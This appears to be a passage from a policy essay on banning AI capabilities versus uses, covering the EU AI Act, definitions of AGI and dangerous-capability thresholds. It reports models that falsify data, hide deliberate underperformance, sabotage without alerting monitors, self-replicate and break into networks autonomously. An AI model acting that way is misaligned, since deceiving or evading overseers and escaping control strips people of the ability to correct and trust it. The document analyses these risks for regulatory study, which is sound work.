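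The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale danger to health, safety, rights or society arising from high-impact capabilities). If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. If the Commission itself designated the model, the developer can ask for a review after six months, but only with new reasons.

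Article 55 of the Act then requires the developer to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

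After the incidents with OpenAI's agents that summer, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would amount to a ban on one model in one market. The developer could repair the model and sell it again, and a competitor's model with the same abilities would stay on sale.

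### The case for regulating uses

The EU's legal powers partly explain why it prohibits uses of AI and not abilities. Legislators based the amending law, like the original Act, on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, so most of the duties begin when a product reaches that market. They also had to justify interfering with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. They defended the new image ban as "closely tailored" because it does not cover pictures made with consent. A ban on the ability to depict a naked body would also have covered medical software that simulates anatomy.

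A use is also easier to prove than an ability. A regulator needs the software, some records and perhaps a witness to show that an employer used AI to read its staff's emotions. Showing that a model could help someone shut down a power grid requires a test, and the developer can dispute how realistic the test was and how hard the testers should have tried to draw out the ability.

Courts also have long experience judging what people did and what they intended. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, US senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount the episode in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require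 Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor make a general argument for regulating uses of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A model might be capable of running a bank's payments, for example, but it has no power over them until the bank gives it access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely. They want governments and companies to control how much power AI systems get, through audits, monitoring, limited access rights and automatic shut-offs.

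Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, as with searches for software flaws. An attacker who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then write a persuasive email. A marketer might make the same requests. Restricting persuasive writing would hurt honest users, so they would put the defences in email filters, browsers and staff training instead. In biology, they would screen orders for dangerous materials.

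Their essay describes a robot much like Warner's coffee robot, but sent out to get paperclips as quickly as possible. They say that a robot that ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips would immediately be shut down and redesigned. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that takes orders too literally should fail early, while the stakes are low.

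Narayanan and Kapoor think that trying to keep powerful AI in few hands would make the world less safe, because defenders would lose tools for finding their own weaknesses and many products would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. They also object on principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. But they concede that such limits might be necessary if future AI were a superintelligence. Their case for regulating uses therefore depends on their forecast that people will be able to keep control of AI. Warner and Bengio do not share that forecast.

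### Harm before anyone buys the product

Use-based bans leave a gap because a model can do damage before its developer sells it. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the Act covers internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings under which it would, along with several objections. One reading relies on the phrase "own use in the Union", which could cover a company that runs an unreleased system in its Paris office but would be hard to apply to one that runs it only in San Francisco. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, points out that California's law SB 53, by contrast, explicitly mentions internal deployment.

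The attack on Hugging Face shows why the gap matters. The harm occurred during testing, the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on to reveal bad behaviour. Prosecutors would have struggled to identify an offender under a law that punished people for using AI to hack, because OpenAI's agents acted on their own. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

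Still, the damage was limited and OpenAI could learn from it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that systems will fail while the stakes are low. The incident supports a ban only if some future system's first serious failure could cause irreparable damage. Bengio believes this is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor call it speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is above zero.

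The gap also results partly from how the EU wrote its law. Running an unreleased model inside a company is a use of that model, and a legislature could restrict it with an ordinary rule about conduct, such as a ban on giving the model an open internet connection without monitoring. But the rule would need to specify which models were dangerous enough to be covered, so a model's abilities would still determine who had to obey, much as they do in the EU's high-impact category.

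Theft is harder to address with a ban on uses, because someone who steals a model's weights will ignore any limit on how to use them. Only a ban on building the model would rule out its theft. The AI Act instead requires developers to secure their models, and Narayanan and Kapoor list theft among the shocks that society should prepare to withstand, for instance by fixing software faster.

How much that ban would achieve depends on how soon someone else builds the same thing. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their 2026 essay that hostile states can match the leading models within months, so restrictions cause little delay. They would rather work on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. But they admit that this would require lawmaking, funding and cooperation between agencies, which they think the US government does poorly, and that schools, hospitals and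 power grids are under-defended now. If that is right, a delay of a few months could help, provided somebody used it to improve those defences.

The argument from theft could also justify banning too many models, since thieves could steal any valuable model, including those already on sale. Most thefts would not be catastrophic, so the argument supports a capability-based ban only for models so dangerous that no achievable level of security would be enough, and someone would have to decide which models those were.

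### Chemicals and uranium

Arms control has examples of both approaches. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, whether a chemical is banned depends mainly on its purpose. The convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore use chlorine legally, but nobody may put it in an artillery shell. The ban covers all toxic chemicals, so inventing a new one doesn't get around it.

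The quantity requirement makes it possible to judge an owner's intent without relying on what the owner says. For example, a laboratory testing gas masks has no use for fifty tonnes of nerve agent. AI offers no comparable clue, because both defenders and attackers can use a single copy of a model repeatedly without using it up.

Limits on enriched uranium apply to the material itself. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need between 3% and 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67% for fifteen years, whatever the purpose.

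A capability-based ban resembles the 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment, because it would apply above a stated level regardless of the owner's intentions. The main difference is that capabilities are harder to measure consistently. Two competent laboratories will find nearly the same share of uranium-235 in a sample, but a model's score depends on how testers elicit its abilities. Models can also gain abilities that nobody planned, whereas uranium doesn't become enriched by accident. A capability limit could also restrict legitimate use more. Many power stations can run on fuel at or near 3.67%, far below weapons grade, but defenders and attackers want the same skill at finding software flaws.

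Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. This is a strong objection to relying on control of finished models, which people can copy as easily as any other file. The objection is weaker for training, where Gladstone AI proposed its legal limit, because training requires specialised chips, which are physical goods that a government can count.

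## Can human-level or superhuman AI be defined precisely enough to ban?

To obey a ban on AGI or superintelligence, an AI developer would need to know in advance whether a system will fall under the ban, much as the operator of an enrichment plant knows in advance how much uranium-235 its product will contain. Drafters can define the banned system by comparing it with people, setting a score on a set of tests, or stating what damage it could do.

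### Comparison with people

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, and many definitions have followed. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) reviews nine of them. One of the most popular definitions describes a machine that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, but it doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

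Morris and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, first published their own scheme in November 2023. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how many kinds of task it does that well). A general system must also be able to learn new skills.

| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
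| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" means that the comparison group for English writing, for example, includes only adults fluent in English. In September 2023 the researchers placed ChatGPT at level 1, because it wrote short essays and simple code competently but did worse at most other tasks. They thought level 2 came closest to what most people mean by AGI.

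A capability-based ban could borrow their rule that a system reaches a level once it can do the tasks, even if nobody has deployed it. But they didn't supply an official list of tasks, and they acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing the tests, and that both remain tied to Google DeepMind. A legislature could hardly let a company that builds frontier models decide which of its competitors' systems are illegal.

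Whether AI counts as human-level also depends on which people it is compared with. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre reserves the term "full" AGI for a system that matches or beats top experts at essentially every mental task, which no single person can do. A model could easily meet the first standard without meeting the second.

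Superintelligence would be hard to recognise with tests written for people, even though it would be far ahead of everyone, because such tests stop being informative once a system answers nearly everything correctly. Burnell and colleagues say that even a system at the 99th percentile in every area would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of people captures the full range of human ability.

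Theorists do have a scale without this ceiling. The Legg-Hutter measure, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses as its reference point, adds up how well a system would do in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler environments. An inspector could never calculate the score exactly, because an environment's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it, and there is no general method for finding that length. *From AGI to ASI* treats intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and superintelligence need no precise thresholds. That is reasonable for a research paper, but a criminal court has to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold.

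### A score on a test battery

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It scores AI systems on ten domains of ability, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities tend to go together in people's test results.

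| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
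| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, write and calculate quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are now old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on their 2025 scores. So the models that a ban would now affect have no official score.

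A score gives a developer more guidance than a phrase such as "human-level", because a company could test a model at intervals during training and stop well short of the limit. But Hendrycks and colleagues designed their battery of tests for research. They specify tasks and give examples, and leave the grading to whoever runs the tests, so two honest graders could put the same model on opposite sides of a legal limit. They also say that other weightings would be reasonable.

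Burnell and colleagues propose keeping test questions private, so that a model cannot have seen the answers in training, and having an independent body check the results. Developers could not then run the official test themselves, so they would have to submit unfinished models to the examiner or estimate the result from their own tests. Companies now sometimes train on questions like those in a test to raise their scores, but a ban would give them a reason to make their models score low to avoid prosecution.

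Whether an AI counts as human-level can also depend on the tools it has. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, though they admit that this is like calling a person more intelligent because they have a calculator. Under a ban based on such tests, a model could be legal when its developer finished training it but become illegal once a customer connected it to a database and a web browser.

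### One system, several verdicts

Suppose that a system scores 90 out of 100 in nine of the ten domains and zero in long-term memory storage. Its average is:

(9 × 90 + 0) ÷ 10 = 81

Now suppose that a law bans any system that is human-level across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the wording that Sanders and Casar propose. The system's legal status would depend on how a court read the phrase:

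| Reading | Result |
|---|---|
| Human-level at most tasks | Banned, if 90 counts as human-level |
| An average of at least 80 | Banned, by one point |
| An average of at least 85 | Legal |
| Human-level in every domain | Legal, because it has no stored memory |
| Human-level in every domain, or easy to modify until it is | Banned, if an engineer could easily add memory and close the small gaps elsewhere |

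Even the first reading is open to dispute. A well-educated adult scores 100 on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, so a defence lawyer could argue that the system falls short of human level in all ten domains. The average also depends on how the domains are weighted. It would drop from 81 to 63 if memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no stored memory would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and they advise people to look at all ten scores, not only the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets exceptional ability in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. A legislature could instead use the geometric mean (the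 tenth root of the product of the ten scores), which would give this system a score of zero.

This fits the everyday meaning of "general" better but would make a poor ban, because a developer could stay within the law by leaving out one ability. A system that forgets each conversation could still write a working attack on a power grid in a single session. Developers can also make up for missing memory by giving a model very long documents to read or a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI able to engineer a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure could arrive before AGI. Their score measures how closely a system resembles an educated person, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the system is.

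### Defining AI by its effects

Some definitions refer to what a system achieves. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could measure this, but only after the system had been on sale for some time. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

A definition based on harm matches the reason for a ban much more closely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Sanders and Casar include a similar test, based on disempowering humanity, as an alternative to their comparison with people. Under these definitions, a system that could defeat every army would qualify even if it failed at unrelated tasks.

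Developers would find it very hard to know in advance whether they were breaking such a law. Nobody can safely run the decisive test, and the answer depends partly on outside conditions, such as how well governments protect their weapons and power grids. An unchanged system might become illegal because those defences got worse.

The draft treaty gets around this by setting separate limits on AI development and presuming that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Developers can check whether they are within the limits, so they get fair warning. But whether a developer has broken the law then depends almost entirely on the limits, and the definition of superintelligence mainly explains why they exist.

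### Uneven ability and the release of Astra

All these definitions are harder to use because AI improves unevenly. Models are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, so there is no recognisable point at which they reach human level overall. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that this will continue, and that the first AGI will therefore already be superhuman at many tasks.

AI models' abilities were very uneven in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and helped solve long-standing open problems in the field. Yet a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, missed many known safety violations when the AI Security Institute tested it as a monitor. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that frontier models could not finish a children's Pokémon game, which he considers easier and more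 clearly defined than most office jobs.

Such gaps can close quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system works out what to do in unfamiliar environments, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, as Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize says in OpenAI's announcement. A new game requires that kind of skill, so the Pokémon example may not hold for the latest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that AI is outpacing the tests meant to measure it. A legislature that relied on a particular weakness to keep today's models legal might have to rewrite the law within a year.

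OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced his bill. OpenAI's president, Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that AI experts disputed his claim.

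If a ban on developing AGI had already been in force, and Astra was AGI, OpenAI would have broken it during training, months before a court could hear the case. A prosecutor would have quoted Brockman, and OpenAI's lawyers would have quoted the experts who disagreed with him. Neither side could have cited a published score on the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues. If the law had banned only release, a judge would have had a few days to act, because OpenAI was giving Astra to selected organisations first and to paying customers soon afterwards. Companies would also stop calling their products AGI, so a ban could not rely on how developers describe them.

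OpenAI was much more definite about one of Astra's abilities, saying that the model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own safety rules. Seven months before Hendrycks proposed his AGI score, he and his co-authors wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that policy decisions should depend on advances in cyberattack, virology and autonomous AI research, not on an unspecified threshold for AGI. They thought "superintelligence" a more useful term because it is less vague.

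### Aguirre's three-part target

Aguirre, a physicist and one of the campaigners who called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, tries to describe AGI by its design. He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining three properties:

- **Autonomy:** the system carries out long or complex tasks without much human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so.
- **Generality:** it does many kinds of task, including some it was not trained for, and can learn new ones.
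- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

A system that lacks one of these would stay legal. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one job. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any expert but cannot do anything else. A highly intelligent general system that only answered questions would also be allowed, though its developer would have to register it before training and pass a safety review before releasing it.

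The *Keep the Future Human* website says systems with all three properties "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". Aguirre's detailed rules would apply this through strict licensing. A developer would need a regulator's approval before training such a system, and would then have to show that people could control it and that nobody could remove its off switch. Only models above a separate compute limit would be banned outright. But if nobody can yet provide the guarantees, the licensing requirement would work as a ban for now.

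Aguirre would back it up with strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if the developer was not careless. Courts already apply this rule to explosives and wild animals. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. He hopes companies would then choose safer designs even before a regulator existed.

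This makes the law easier for a developer to obey, because a company can decide before training to build a program that only predicts protein shapes, but it cannot decide whether a general model will score 79 or 81. The proposal would also have classified Astra more clearly than the word "AGI" did. Astra works in many fields, does expert-level work in several of them and can operate software by itself, so it very probably has all three properties.

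Autonomy is the weak point of Aguirre's three-part definition, because engineers can add it later by connecting a question-answering model to tools and running it in a loop. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that prevents this. He suggests training models with a deliberately limited ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid questions about how to act. His definition also covers any system that someone could easily make autonomous. Unless those designs work, almost every strong general model would therefore count as autonomous, and only the other two parts of the definition would limit what is banned.

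A passive system can also be dangerous in the hands of a dangerous user. Aguirre accepts that this applies to an expert virology system, which he would regulate more strictly even if it were narrow. To critics who say his limits would sacrifice too much, he replies that people could get most of the benefits by combining several specialised programs under human supervision. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

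Aguirre's definitions have the same problem of comparison, since "expert-level across a broad range of tasks" doesn't specify which experts or how many tasks. He wants the definition of anything banned outright to be as precise as possible, so he uses a compute limit to block superintelligence. For powerful systems below that limit, he accepts grey areas and expects standards bodies, regulators and courts to work out what the terms mean.

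### Whether a law needs an exact definition

Legislatures often leave such details to officials and judges. Drivers must take reasonable care and manufacturers must not sell unsafe products, and officials and judges decide how these rules apply in cases that no legislator foresaw. A regulator with similar discretion over AI could consider all of a system's abilities, so that a harmless weakness would not exempt it. It could also act against a developer that stopped one point below a numerical limit. The European Commission already has a similar power over the EU's high-impact category.

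Criminal punishment needs more precision, because people should be able to find out what is illegal before they do it. A vague offence also lets officials choose whom to prosecute. In the United States, courts can strike down a criminal law for either reason. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered earlier crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply that part, judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky that version was. The court did not object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

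That distinction is a problem for a definition based on a system's ability to destroy or disempower humanity, because a judge would have to imagine what the system might do in circumstances that had never occurred. A law based on recorded test results or a developer's actions would be safer. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can declare it incompatible with human rights law, which requires criminal offences to be reasonably foreseeable.

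Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court said that companies can be expected to study the rules before they act, and may be able to ask a regulator what a rule means. It also tolerated more vagueness where the penalties were civil, and said that a law was fairer if it punished only people who knew what they were doing. Frontier AI developers are few, rich and well advised, so the argument that a vague ban is unfair is weaker for them than for a student experimenting with an open-weight model.

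A legislature could give the regulator a broad definition of AGI to guide its decisions, and define the crime narrowly. The regulator would examine each proposed model and issue a written decision, which the developer could appeal. The crime would be training a model without applying, or continuing after a refusal. A developer who had been refused could not claim that the meaning of AGI was unclear to them.

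This would still leave the regulator with great power over competing companies, and it would not settle who had to apply. A developer that believed its next model would be ordinary would not apply. The duty to apply has to depend on something the developer can check before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model or compare it with a person.

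## Could a ban name specific dangerous abilities, and can they be measured?

A legislature could ban a list of abilities it considers dangerous without defining human-level intelligence. Advisers most often name helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, self-replicating, deceiving overseers or resisting shutdown, and automating AI research. With a list, developers would not have to argue over how to average ten kinds of mental ability. But the law would have to state how much of each ability is too much, and examiners would need a test to measure it.

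### How developers set thresholds

AI companies already write such limits for themselves. A company starts with a harm, such as hackers causing a blackout, and works back to the ability that would make it much more likely. It chooses tests as indirect measures of that ability and decides in advance which safeguards a model needs once it reaches the limit. OpenAI first published its rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. No model was then close to the levels they describe.

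| Threshold | Ability that meets it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, "Critical" | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help; or planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "High" (2025 wording) | Giving people with basic technical training "meaningful" help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
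| Anthropic, biology and chemistry, "CB-1" | Help with making known weapons |
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry, "CB-2" | Help with making new weapons |

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold describes what a model does by itself, so an examiner can test it by giving the model a target and watching what it does. Anthropic's weapons thresholds describe the help a model gives a person. To test that, an examiner has to compare people who have the model with people who don't, and the result depends on who those people are and what other tools they have.

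OpenAI's weapons threshold has the same problem, which OpenAI partly addresses by using a fixed 2021 baseline. Without a fixed date, testers would compare each new model with a world that already had the previous one, so small increases could add up to a large danger without any model crossing the threshold. But no test can settle what counts as "meaningful" help or how many systems count as "many".

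These thresholds trigger safeguards, not prohibitions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in its newest work. It tightened security, concluded that its model Astra did meet the threshold, and released it the following month. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for a company, because a mistake leads only to some unnecessary precautions. If a criminal law used the same standard, courts would convict developers for failing to prove that a model lacks a capability. A licensing law could use the standard more fairly, since licence applicants normally have to supply the evidence.

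### Help with weapons

Most tests of this ability use written tasks. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) covers knowledge questions, long virology tasks, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and trials with volunteers. In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders gave an average score of 25% to those who had only the internet and 63% to those who also had Opus 4. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model would give a dangerous amount of help, and released it with stricter safeguards.

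Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill as well as a good plan, and that skill is much harder to learn from text. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks related to making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. So few people in either group succeeded that the study could have missed a modest effect, and it used models that are now more than a year old. Still, the result is a reason not to base a law on written exams.

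More recent evidence suggests greater danger. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, as having reached CB-1. Anthropic judges that the model has not reached CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A ban on models that help with known weapons would therefore probably cover Mythos 5. It might also cover Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in 2026 and which, according to Anthropic, is the same underlying model. The two differ in their safeguards, so Fable 5 would be illegal if the ban applied to the underlying model, but if it applied to what customers can get, Fable 5 would be legal for as long as the safeguards held. The commentator thezvi observes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the biology filters among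 these safeguards also catch a broad range of other questions.

Nuclear weapons are different because no model can supply the enriched uranium or plutonium. Much of the relevant knowledge is also secret, so only examiners with security clearance could write a serious test, and a developer could not fully check its own model before submitting it.

### Autonomous cyberattack

The evidence is best for cyberattack, because an examiner can build a computer network and see whether the model breaks in. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also gives models shorter, self-contained exercises and records how long each would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and estimated the rest. A model's "time horizon" is the length of exercise, measured in expert time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports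 a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Suppose that a legislature had set the limit at one hour when the best model stood at 16 minutes. Models would need about 1.9 doublings to reach it:

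1.9 × 8 months ≈ 15 months

1.9 × 4.7 months ≈ 9 months

Many bills take longer than nine months to become law.

The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of AISI's exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and its curve is fitted to a small number of models. Still, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. At either rate, a fixed limit would quickly go out of date.

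Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat AISI's trend by a wide margin, and the exercises were too easy to measure their full ability. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises on every attempt. Attackers also seem to be using such skills. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). Better detection may explain part of that rise.

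AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It is a simulated company network that follows many of the usual rules of good defence. Earlier simulations contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one had no planted route. The results appear in Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

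| Model | Completed runs in which it took the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold.

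But AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A defence lawyer could add that OpenAI's wording refers to real-world systems and that Zero Energy is not one. A company that had applied the Critical label itself would find that argument hard to win.

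A ban that copied OpenAI's wording would make both Astra models illegal, though companies and the public have used them for weeks or months. A regulator would also have to examine Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as its strongest models for cyber work. To keep current products legal, a legislature would have to set its limit above Critical, and nobody has yet written a threshold or built a test for that level.

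### Self-replication

A model is a set of files, so any program that can run a copy command has, in the simplest sense, the self-copying ability that the Beijing statement ruled out. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University connected two open-weight models to software that let them operate a computer, and told the models to replicate themselves. Meta's model started a working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90%. The researchers concluded that AI had crossed the red line on self-replication.

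AISI set a higher standard with RepliBench, a set of tests published in April 2025. To spread without permission, a model on a company's guarded computers would have to get hold of its own weights, obtain money or computing power, install the copy, and keep it running despite attempts to remove it. RepliBench has 86 tasks in 20 families that cover these steps. Given ten tries at each task, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when only the hardest version of each family was counted. It had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

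AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, put the best models' success rate on its replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. These figures predate Astra, whose skill at breaking into networks would presumably help with some of the steps in replication.

Whether products on sale would be illegal depends almost entirely on the definition. If copying files on an open computer is enough, a ban would cover most open-weight models that can operate a computer, including some from 2024. If the model has to complete the whole chain against real security, a prosecutor would need stronger evidence than RepliBench provides. It tests the steps separately, and a model that succeeds at each step half the time would rarely complete four in a row:

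0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

This assumes that success at one step doesn't make the next more likely. It also assumes a single try, though a model trying to escape could try again. The stricter definition fits the danger better, since a program that copies itself with its owner's help is not the concern. But it would allow a model until testers had evidence that it could escape, and by then a test with imperfect isolation might itself cause the escape.

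### Deceiving overseers and resisting shutdown

The Beijing signatories wanted to rule out AI that can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators. The word "consistently" matters because any model that can write a spy novel can write a convincing lie. Overseers need to know whether a model tends to deceive them and whether they would notice. Their ability to notice depends on their own tools as well as on the model.

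OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes tests of the model's inclination and ability to deceive. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research job in which it could falsify data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider this substantial evidence that Astra was well behaved, partly because it had only three days for testing and partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance when told to, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the company's monitors. Astra therefore seems less inclined to deceive than Sol, but more capable of it.

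The newer model would fare worse than the older one under a ban on the ability, but better under a ban on the tendency. The companies' own risk assessments also cover both ability and tendency. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the risk from a related model's misbehaviour had been assessed as "very low". By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment for new models to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

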